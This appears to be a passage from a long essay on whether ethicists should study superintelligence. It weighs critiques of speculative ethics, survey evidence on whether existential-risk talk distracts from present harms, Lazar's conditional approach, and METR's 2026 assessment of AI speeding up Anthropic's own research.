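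Nordmann also offers a test for reasonable extrapolations, and AI today fares differently on it than most of his own examples did. He says that one can recognise such extrapolations without studying the imagined future, for instance by checking whether the vision underlies research that somebody currently funds. Meta and other companies now fund research that aims at superintelligence or at AI that improves itself, so by Nordmann's test ethicists have good reason to examine the vision behind this work. He would want them to ask whether the companies' promises are credible and whether anyone needs the result before they ask how to live with a superintelligence.

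### Who gains from the belief

Since 2025, critics of AI have combined Nordmann's complaint with charges about money, power and faith. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, the literary scholar O'Sullivan points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the systems they warn about. He thinks the warnings benefit them, because a company that may be making humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation without steady profits, and its executives can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to be in charge. He argues that the fundamental question is "who benefits from making us believe" that human-level AI is coming, not whether it is.

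A belief can be profitable whether or not it is true, just as a drug company can profit from both working and useless drugs. But a speaker's interests affect how strong their word is as evidence. Suppose a listener gives a claim about superintelligence a 20% chance of being true, and thinks an executive would make it with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false. Hearing the executive make the claim should raise the listener's estimate only to about 22%. If the speaker instead stood to lose by the claim, and would make it with 50% probability if it were true and 10% if it were false, the estimate should rise from 20% to about 56%.

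O'Sullivan's charge is therefore a good reason to discount statements by Sam Altman and Elon Musk, his main examples. But it has no bearing on an argument whose premises anyone can check, such as the one based on the growth equation.

Commercial interests also differ between companies. Announcing distant dangers may help a company raise money for future products, but one that sells current products may gain by dismissing them. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, called for attention to current problems and expressed scepticism about futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has also criticised the focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

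The second charge is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people choose. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for it in the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two scholarly databases in September 2024 and kept 81 of the 233 entries after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. At least two of the three read each paper. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure or politics that AI development depends on. Most presented AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities keep rising. The reviewers cite Nordmann and add that numerical forecasts make such futures seem precise. One paper put the chance of human-level AI "within the next few years" at 5%, and another claimed that one type of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%.

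This is a fair criticism of those 81 papers but a weak criticism of the wider debate. Much of the work on economic limits appeared outside journals, as Davidson's report did, or after September 2024, as did Whitfill and Wu's estimates of computing bottlenecks and Ord's analysis of generation time. Bareis and colleagues also overstate their political evidence. They list the investor Marc Andreessen among the people whose ties to the White House helped put existential risk on the American agenda, but he is one of the best-known opponents of that worry.

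Determinism is a fault in some company statements. O'Sullivan objects to executives who say that nobody can stop progress when they mean that nobody can stop them. But the scenarios don't depend on determinism. Chalmers's defeaters include government bans, and the legislators behind the 2026 bill obviously thought that people have a choice.

An older charge is that these scenarios resemble religion. In 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who said claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about such risks, quotes the remark to dispute this kind of dismissal. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces the singularity to science fiction and to fantasies of omnipotence and immortality, and mentions its nickname, "the rapture of the geeks". Bareis and colleagues find an "almost messianic confidence"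 in some papers that treat machine consciousness as only a matter of time.

These resemblances may explain why the idea attracts people, and they are a good reason to distrust one's own enthusiasm for it, but they can't show that it is false. The point about consciousness also misses the main arguments, since neither Bostrom's nor Chalmers's requires the machine to feel anything. It is more useful to ask whether believers will say what would change their minds. Vinge did so in 1993, when he described the levelling-off in hardware that would show he was wrong.

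Grba's one complaint about the content of the belief is that Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over the world but never explains how it would come to exist. This is unfair, because Bostrom's book compares several routes to superintelligence and estimates how hard each would be. A fair complaint would be that his explanation depends on recalcitrance staying low, for which he has little evidence.

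### Whether the scenarios distract from present harms

Nordmann's point that ethical concern is scarce has become the most common complaint about talk of superintelligence. The complaint is that worrying about extinction leads people to neglect biased algorithms, misinformation, invasions of privacy and the treatment of workers already managed by software. Thorstad makes it too, alongside his objections to the growth assumptions. This is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it.

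Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in premises. The first says that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate public debate about policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame the debate around future risks.
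- It leads politicians to focus their bills on possible future developments.

According to the second premise, if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a defender of the scenarios has to reject at least one.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk had brought in money, they add, some of it could pay for work on present harms. On the second effect, they reply that academics, politicians and campaigners, as well as executives, signed the best-known public statement about extinction risk.

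Attributing the investment to ChatGPT overlooks why the companies were founded. OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to make powerful AI benefit humanity, and former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic as a safer alternative. Ideas about superintelligence may well have helped to create the companies that later attracted the investment. That would support the first effect, but it wouldn't show that anyone paid less attention to bias or surveillance as a result. The second premise needs separate evidence, and its defenders have offered very little. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training AI systems. Readers who discount what executives say should consider this too, though it doesn't make the reasoning any worse.

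The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were split into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

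Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up probability and seriousness, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study used all three measures. If the scenarios distract people, those who read about existential threats should rate immediate risks lower.

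| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First measured | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for values below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would be expected to pass that threshold by luck even if none were true.

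The second study offers some evidence of distraction. People who had read about existential threats rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P-value narrowly missed the significance threshold. The larger third study did not replicate this effect. Its unadjusted figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

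The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point in both studies that used the five-point scale. In the third study, all groups still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Reading a few alarming headlines evidently does not stop people from caring about bias or job losses.

But a participant in these experiments could rate every danger 10 out of 10, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. The experiments measured the opinions of members of the public after a single short exposure, so they can't show how years of debate affect the bills that legislators write, the grants that foundations make or the topics that young researchers choose. The first two studies also asked about support for a petition on responsible AI, and the second also asked about support for AI regulation.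 These questions are closer to political choices, but the article's test of the distraction charge uses only the three ratings.

In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concludes that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Hoes adds that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems, which is about as much as the data support. A defender of work on existential risk went much further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, writing that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true".

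Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting political engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also say that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction scenarios are unlikely to have diverted much public attention from other issues. Any serious distraction is more likely among the few people who set budgets and write laws.

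As evidence about those people, O'Sullivan says that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest duties on the largest future models, and that Britain built a taskforce around extreme risks. He adds that even the European Union's AI Act, which regulates present harms, has a section on systemic risks from the most general models. He also describes philanthropists who fund research on AI catastrophe, and young academics who take up the subject because it is funded.

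These examples show that governments have taken future risks seriously, but not that they would otherwise have done more about present ones. Even a fall in the share of money going to present harms would not prove that. If present harms receive 80% of a $100 million budget, and alarm about superintelligence raises the budget to $150 million while cutting their share to 60%, their funding rises from $80 million to $90 million. To show that the alarm distracts from present harms, someone would have to estimate what those harms would have received without it, for example by comparing similar funders or legislatures that were more and less exposed to the alarm.

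The objection is most plausible when applied to researchers' careers, because a person who spends ten years studying superintelligence can't spend those years studying surveillance. But some of these researchers might otherwise have gone into physics or finance.

### Whether probability should decide what ethicists study

Ethicists have limited attention and need some way to choose their subjects, even if nobody has shown that superintelligence takes attention from present harms. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She thinks the worry about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, science would advance without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, and a scenario's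 probability is only one part of judging that.

An unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. A harm of size 1,000 with a 1% chance of happening has an expected size of 10, while a harm of size 5 with a 90% chance has an expected size of 4.5. Someone who studied only likely events would study the second harm and ignore the first, although the first is worse on average.

But the value of studying a problem depends on how much of the harm the work could prevent, as well as on the problem's size. If ethical work could remove only a thousandth of the first harm, it would save 0.01 units. If it could remove a tenth of the second, it would save 0.45, and the present problem would deserve the effort. Roache's standard therefore does not automatically favour superintelligence, and it can support the critics if they are right that today's harms are much easier to reduce.

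Nordmann's complaint also exposes a weakness in Roache's standard. If the first harm were a hundred times larger, addressing it would again save more, 1 unit against 0.45. When nobody knows the probabilities, whoever imagines the biggest disaster can always win the comparison. The only protection is to examine the "if" and give little weight to numbers that lack evidence. Roache's standard therefore needs the scrutiny that Nordmann demands, although she is right that a low probability should not end the discussion by itself.

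Her warning that science would lack guidance is less of a problem for Nordmann than it seems, because he allows ethicists to examine research before any product exists, including who pays for it, what its promoters promise and whether they exaggerate. He also accepts wild scenarios as thought experiments. Philosophers have learned a good deal from imagining a brain in a vat without believing in one. But his approach leaves out preparation for something improbable but disastrous, which is the main reason people give for thinking about superintelligence in advance.

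Later writers have tried to say how much speculation is acceptable for which purpose. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends it as a way to notice values, reframe issues and raise questions that people would otherwise miss. These benefits don't depend on the imagined technology being likely. The philosopher Armin Grunwald credits the dispute with making ethicists pay more attention to what anyone can know about the future, and argues that they should examine the assumptions about the future that their conclusions depend on.

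Maslen (2015) proposes in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, a piece for the Oxford Martin School, that the more ethicists have to guess about a technology's features, the more theoretical their inquiry should stay, and that they cannot base any practical recommendations on an idealised technology. By this rule, ethicists might learn something about obligation by imagining a perfectly obedient superintelligence, but they could not use that scenario to recommend legislation.

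The rule works well for detailed proposals, such as a legal code for machines whose abilities nobody knows, but it is too strict for advice that would hold across many versions of the future. A recommendation that companies report how much of their research AI already does requires almost no guesses about superintelligence, and would be useful even if no intelligence explosion ever came. Seth Lazar defends looking ahead on a similar condition, that present technology and institutions still constrain the answer.

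## The case for conditional study within limits

Asking what would follow if AI systems gained particular abilities is a middle course between forecasting a superintelligence and refusing to discuss one. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defends this approach in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). Anticipatory ethics is the study of a technology's ethical problems before it is deployed, in order to shape the technology.

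Lazar concedes a lot to the critics. Earlier writers predicted that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers, that targeted advertising would turn users into puppets, and that AI-generated text would destroy democratic institutions. They inferred what a technology would do from what it could do, and the actual effects were smaller or more complicated. He also complains that writers on existential risk neglect the likelier futures in which AI kills nobody but changes society irreversibly.

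### When to look ahead

He thinks looking ahead is most worthwhile under four conditions:

1. The technology is improving rapidly.
2. A research discovery could soon be in use across society.
3. The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
4. People can do something in advance that would affect the outcome.

These conditions exclude many speculative scenarios. Factories that assemble goods molecule by molecule, one of Nordmann's examples, easily met the third condition but failed the first. Lazar adds that ethicists can do little to shape nanotechnology beyond advising whether it should go ahead. AI developers, by contrast, choose how their systems behave, and outsiders can influence those choices.

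The second condition is the most disputed, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Lazar replies that the companies paying for AI research also own much of the software that other organisations run on, and can add a new model to it with an update. Google's founders took about five years to turn their doctoral research into a search method used by hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, Facebook could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. But a hospital that receives a model overnight may still need ten years to reorganise around it. Lazar's reply therefore works best for harms that require only access to a system, such as manipulation or fraud.

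His main example of success is research on biased algorithms. He says these algorithms have done less harm than the academic literature gave reason to fear, because researchers exposed the bias early and companies fixed it. That is plausible, though anyone whose warning fails to come true can claim the same credit. His cases are photo labelling, search results and facial recognition, all of which people were already using. They show the value of testing new systems quickly, which critics of speculative ethics also support.

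### The technological horizon

Lazar limits this work to what he calls the technological horizon, the possible futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. The imagined system has to be a plausible extension of today's AI, and the society around it has to stay roughly as it is. The first restriction is needed because almost anything is imaginable without it, and people can influence a purely hypothetical machine only by stopping AI research altogether. The second keeps the analyst from having to invent a whole society as well.

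Even inside the horizon, Lazar advises ethicists to look for particular hazards and opportunities rather than predict how everything will turn out. These are features of a system that make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. His running example is the AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out long tasks without supervision. Agents might stay too unreliable for most work for years, match a competent person at a computer, or surpass people at everything. He thinks all three cases deserve study, whichever is most likely.

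A few large companies already have great power over the people who use their platforms. That power will probably grow if the companies' AI agents also do people's shopping, booking and correspondence. Lazar presents this as one pressure among many and doesn't conclude that the companies will take control. Designers or regulators could counter it, for example by giving people access to an agent that no platform owns.

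This method avoids technological determinism, because the outcome also depends on what people do. Its weakness is that a list of separate hazards and opportunities doesn't settle whether the dangers outweigh the benefits. A legislature voting on whether to ban superintelligence has to make that judgement, and the list can only inform it.

### Whether transformative AI lies within the horizon

Agents are an easy case. Lazar's harder one is transformative AI, which he defines as AI that rapidly and radically changes more or less every sector of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He offers two tests for whether ethicists can usefully study it now:

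- Is it likely to come from systems relevantly similar to today's?
- Is the rest of the world likely to be much the same as now when it arrives?

He answers yes to both. He sees a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, which leaves little time for either the technology or society to become unrecognisable. He expects its design to be at least as close to today's systems as R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is to OpenAI's much older GPT-2. The companies now leading the field will probably build it, so people can already influence it. Ethicists could prepare something like standard operating procedures and adapt them at short notice when the details become clear.

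R1 and GPT-2 are an awkward example for his argument, however. They share a basic design, but someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly could not have predicted R1's abilities from it. Lazar recalls that many people once thought fluent language would require human-level general AI. Similar design is a good reason to think that today's training and testing methods will still be useful, but a much weaker reason to think that anyone can foresee the abilities of later systems.

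An intelligence explosion would make the first test harder to pass. If AI systems redesign their successors many times, the last may have little in common with the first. If nine-tenths of what researchers know about a system remains true after each redesign, only about a third of it will remain true after ten. So the more confident people are in a long, rapid explosion, the less they can claim to know about the superintelligence at the end of it.

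The second test has a similar problem. Society might look familiar on the day transformative AI arrives, but by Lazar's own definition it would not stay familiar for long. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related point in Mounk's interview *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, saying that AI will affect the economy, politics and culture at once and that nobody can study one while ignoring the rest. Lazar's tests make a good case for studying the first systems that transform society and the early period of their use, but a much weaker case for studying what comes after.

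### Three ways to study it

Lazar proposes three methods, each more ambitious than the last. In the most cautious, which he calls internal critique, the critic examines a company's vision of the future on its own terms. The critic need only believe that someone is trying to realise the vision, not that it will come true. Nordmann allowed something close to this when he said that ethicists may examine the promises behind currently funded research.

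The second method is to look for assumptions in existing theories and institutions that transformative AI would make false. Moral and political theories mostly assume that persons have roughly equal abilities, depend on one another and can all be hurt. A software agent could copy itself, split in two or merge with another agent. If such an agent counted as a person, "one person, one vote" would no longer settle how many votes it gets. Philosophers can list such gaps without filling them, and later researchers could start from that list.

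The third method is to build a moral or political theory for a world with transformative AI. Lazar admits this is risky but thinks it is more defensible when the author explains step by step how today's society would become the imagined one. He also argues that holding society fixed would be the greater mistake, because transformative AI by definition changes everything. His argument is consistent, but it gives up one of the two restrictions that made the horizon useful. The third method therefore has much weaker support than the other two.

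### Acting without foresight

Nearly twenty years earlier, Nick Bostrom considered in *Technological revolutions* (2007) what people can do when they can't foresee a technology's consequences at all. A revolution is hard to judge at its start, he argues, because nobody can predict its long-term effects and it is unclear how much influence anyone has over them. Technological revolutions also reshape culture and perhaps human nature. Alignment Forum's *Technological revolution*, a short summary of the argument, gives mortality, memory and mood as examples of what future technologies might alter. People changed that much might judge the result by different standards from those who made the choice.

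His précis of the argument, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), proposes testing the methods that ethicists use to assess new technologies by asking how they would have performed before earlier revolutions. When people took up farming, population grew rapidly, while nutrition and quality of life at first declined. Printing spread the Bible and helped to bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and centuries later it spread *Mein Kampf*. An American military research programme that began after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik led to the internet.

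Bostrom expects the exercise to make people more modest about prediction, and more alert to effects they tend to overlook, such as changes in culture, population and the balance of power between states. He thinks the most important lesson may be to look at what further technologies a revolution makes possible. He also suggests paying more attention to the institutions that gather information, make decisions and carry them out.

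Printing is also a good test of Lazar's method. A careful observer in 1450 might have reasoned that if copies become cheap, authorities will find it harder to control what people read. That would have been correct and useful, but the observer had no chance of predicting the Reformation, let alone its wars. The Reformation also changed the institutions the observer would have assumed were fixed. Someone using Lazar's method would have predicted the first effect and missed most of what followed, so Bostrom's advice about institutions is a useful addition. A government that can notice and correct its mistakes depends less on foresight. The advice is weakest against very fast change, since institutions need time to learn from their mistakes.

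People can't avoid making assumptions about the future. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that these assumptions already shape private choices and public policy. A government that sets pension contributions for the next forty years is assuming something about wages, lifespans and work in 2066. If it ignores AI, it is still making a forecast that nobody has examined. This is a good argument for examining assumptions, but it doesn't favour any particular scenario.

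### Responsible scepticism

Williams (2026), who teaches at the University of Sussex, reaches a similar position from the sceptical side. His November essay, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and dramatically speed up progress, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. He separates each claim into a direction, such as AI doing more AI research, and a prediction about speed and scale.

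Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible AI scepticism, which doubts the predicted speed and scale. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast, doesn't deny what it can plainly do, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never have. One reason for doubt, which Thorstad also gives, is that such an extraordinary prediction needs extraordinary evidence.

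But Williams holds that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive. At most, he thinks, they show that self-improvement will be slower than believers expect, that superintelligence will be weaker and more uneven, and that the transformation will be more gradual. The strongest arguments are consistent with the predicted direction of change. Sceptics must therefore allow that the believers might be right, and he says this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

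How heavily to weigh a scenario depends on its probability, which the lack of a decisive counterargument doesn't establish. If that lack were Williams's only argument, Nordmann's complaint that Bostrom argued from mere uncertainty would apply to Williams too. But Williams also offers positive evidence, including METR's assessment that AI itself probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

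A forecast can also be right about the direction of change but wrong about how far or how fast it will go. In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, every machine designs a better one, yet progress soon dwindles to almost nothing, so people who predicted superintelligence from the first few rounds would have been wrong. Speed matters just as much for policy. If courts and regulators need fifteen years to adapt to a change, they can cope with one that takes forty years but not with one that takes five. A responsible sceptic and a believer could therefore agree completely about the direction and still need very different laws.

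Conditional study does not require people to agree on when a particular ability will arrive. They can ask what it would do to a particular institution and argue about the timing separately.

### Democratic control, predicted and analysed

Suppose someone fears that superintelligence would end democracy. As a prediction, the fear might take this form: "By 2035, a company will have built a superintelligence that does what its makers intend. Governments will let it decide for them because it decides better, and voters will permanently lose control." That commits its author to four claims:

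1. A company will build a superintelligence by 2035.
2. The system will do what its makers intend.
3. Governments will hand their decisions over to it.
4. Voters will never be able to take those decisions back.

If any one of these is false, so is the prediction. The first depends on all the disputed questions about diminishing returns, computing power and how long each round of improvement takes. The third is a guess about politicians in many countries. Even if all four are true, the prediction doesn't show what anyone could have done differently.

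A conditional analysis might start with the assumption that an AI system gives better advice than officials in most areas of policy, and that a private company owns and updates it under laws like today's. Some features of this arrangement would make it harder for voters to stay in control. Officials might no longer be able to tell good advice from bad, civil servants might lose the skills to do the work themselves, and the company might be able to change the system's aims without asking anyone.

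This author doesn't have to say when such a system will exist, whether it ever will, or whether democracy would survive it. But the conditional claim still requires the author to show that the system is a plausible extension of today's AI, that current law would let the company change its aims, and that officials who rely on AI lose skills. Researchers can investigate much of this now. Lawyers can read existing government contracts for AI systems, and psychologists can compare officials who have used AI advice for a year with colleagues who haven't.

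Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates, a task that most voters and legislators could not do well. The legislature can usually still change the law that sets the bank's goals. Letting a more competent body decide is therefore compatible with democratic control, provided that the public can take the power back. With an AI system, the main hazard is losing that ability. One safeguard is for each ministry to keep enough trained staff to work without the system, and to have them practise doing so.

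An AI adviser that is always right is an idealisation, like the imaginary pill in Maslen's piece for the Oxford Martin School. Maslen contrasts that pill, which cures fatigue and is perfectly safe, with modafinil, a real wakefulness drug that has side effects, works differently in different people and affects how much they later need to sleep. Philosophers can use the imaginary pill to help work out what a surgeon owes a patient, but a medical college can't use it to decide what rules to adopt. The advice to keep trained staff doesn't depend on the AI adviser always being right, and the case for it is stronger if the adviser sometimes fails.

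Lazar uses the same subject to illustrate internal critique. A company may promise a safe or aligned superintelligence without considering how the public would control it. Such a system could do only good and still take people's collective decisions away from them. The post by Meta's Alexandr Wang suits this kind of critique. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the industry should build technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment". Without making any forecast, a critic can take him at his word and ask who could overrule Meta's system, who could change its aims, and which decisions would remain with the public.

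### Whether the horizon depends on the forecast

Lazar argues that transformative AI falls inside the horizon because there is a real chance it will arrive within ten years. Someone who expects it in fifty years could accept his definition of the horizon and still place transformative AI outside it. Each side's answer then depends on its own forecast, and both can claim that the method supports them. Lazar accepts that reasonable experts disagree about where transformative AI lies.

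AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects to drawing such a line at all. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denies that anyone can separate out a class of "speculative risk" and give it lower priority. If the reply is right, a horizon could exclude the most serious dangers just because they are hard to study.

The best reply is to set a horizon for each question instead of each technology. We need to know very little about the future system to decide whether ministries should keep staff who can work without AI, but a great deal to decide what legal rights to give an agent that can make a thousand copies of itself. Authors can also test a recommendation by changing the forecast behind it. If the recommendation makes sense whether superintelligence is five years away, fifty years away or impossible, nobody can have chosen the horizon to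 justify it.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, take a similar approach to disagreements about values. They ask which way the prospect of superintelligence should shift a policy, whatever its starting point, so that people with different political views can use the answer. They acknowledge that developing concrete policies would take further work. This is a usual limitation of the approach, because advice that suits every forecast or every set of values tends to be general. Some preparations, such as a plan for stopping a particular system, make sense only under particular assumptions, so planning them can't avoid the dispute about forecasts.

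### Whether conditional work still lends credibility

Conditional projections may contribute to hype, though Lazar claims they can't plausibly do so, because audiences don't always remember the condition. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes speakers at AI risk conferences who suggest that AI is disrupting the market less than expected, then answer audience questions as if it were causing immense economic upheaval. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read a few headlines about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. The headlines weren't careful conditional analyses, but few members of the public will ever read one.

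The choice of conditions can also mislead. Suppose a research institute publishes twenty papers that each begin "if superintelligence arrives", and none about AI that stalls. Even if every paper is sound, readers could reasonably infer that the institute expects superintelligence, a forecast no author defended. The remedy is to study less dramatic possibilities as well, as Lazar does when he includes agents that remain unreliable for years.

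Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real counterargument to warnings of extinction concerns how the industry has set the terms of debate, not the numbers. It also complains that the press rarely asks where the warnings come from. Bostrom's 2007 chapter gives this complaint some support. Bostrom argues that it is logically sound to consider a speaker's funding, career incentives and possible biases when judging whether to trust a claim, though he warns that debates which allow unlimited personal attacks tend to turn into feuds.

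The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the more people talk about what a future AI might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. This criticism is fair when applied to scenarios that consider only the machine's actions, but much less so when applied to the conditional analysis of democratic control, which is largely about what companies put in their contracts and what governments agree to. If independent researchers stopped doing this work, companies would still publish their own visions of superintelligence, and fewer people would be ready to question them.

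## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Even sceptics accept that companies now use AI to build better AI. This is the beginning of an intelligence explosion only if progress is faster than before, AI is the reason rather than extra staff or computing power, and the faster progress produces better AI that speeds up research again.

AI can accelerate progress without any such feedback. In Ord's example, an AI makes research ten times as fast, but growth never accelerates again after that.

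The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, the organisation behind the time horizon measure, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including a list of what METR saw. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and its spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

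METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI and guesses that the share is "perhaps ≈80%". Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

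People were still in charge of the work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly sped up research by assisting them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the core of model training. But researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

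Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's admission that much of the removed evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, so the full report would not have settled the matter either.

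Still, there are good reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. The result also surprised its own researchers, who had expected diminishing returns to make a marked acceleration unlikely. thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Evidence carries more weight when it changes informed people's minds than when it confirms their views. But METR depended on Anthropic for that evidence, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's remark that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow".

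### What doubled

METR's central number concerns an index of test scores. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic adapted this method for internal use. In *Epoch AI*, hugobowne explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic has shown its index publicly only as a chart, so the statistical consultant behind abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off the plot for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

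METR estimates that since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates the comparison with a hypothetical index that rises by 15 points a year and then by 30. By Epoch's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the horizon in this example would double every four months before the change and every two months after it. However, that rule comes from the public index and may not hold for Anthropic's.

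A straight line on such an index means roughly exponential growth in what the models can do. If the line bends upwards, the percentage growth rate is rising, as it does in the growth equation when *r* is above 1. But hiring more researchers or buying more computers can also bend the line upwards, even if *r* is below 1.

METR warns that Anthropic's growth during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first of them appeared in late 2024, partway through METR's baseline period, so the baseline may average a slow stretch and a faster one.

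Suppose that the index rose at 10 points a year for the first ten months of the baseline and at 20 points a year for the remaining nine. The baseline average would be about 14.7 points a year. A later rate of 28 would be 1.9 times that average but only 1.4 times the rate at the end of the baseline. These numbers are invented, but they show how much of an apparent doubling could come from an earlier change in method.

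The result also depends on a few models that outsiders cannot test. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. In September, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its system card (its report on a model's tests) for Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher still because it includes newer, unreleased models. The rising estimates could mean that progress is still accelerating, but all three lie within METR's confidence interval, so the rise could easily be noise.

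Another problem is that the index mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models may be improving more slowly at choosing promising experiments or noticing misleading results. The index could also err in the other direction, since METR points out that its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Progress on checkable tasks at Anthropic has very probably accelerated, but nobody has shown that its models' research judgement is improving twice as fast.

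### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's 80% refers to the increase in speed, which makes AI's effect smaller than the headline suggests. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without that contribution the rate would have been 1.18, so AI made progress

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast.

The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall acceleration was only 1.3 times, and 2.1 if it was 3 times. Anthropic already used some AI during the baseline period, so AI's total effect compared with using none would be somewhat larger.

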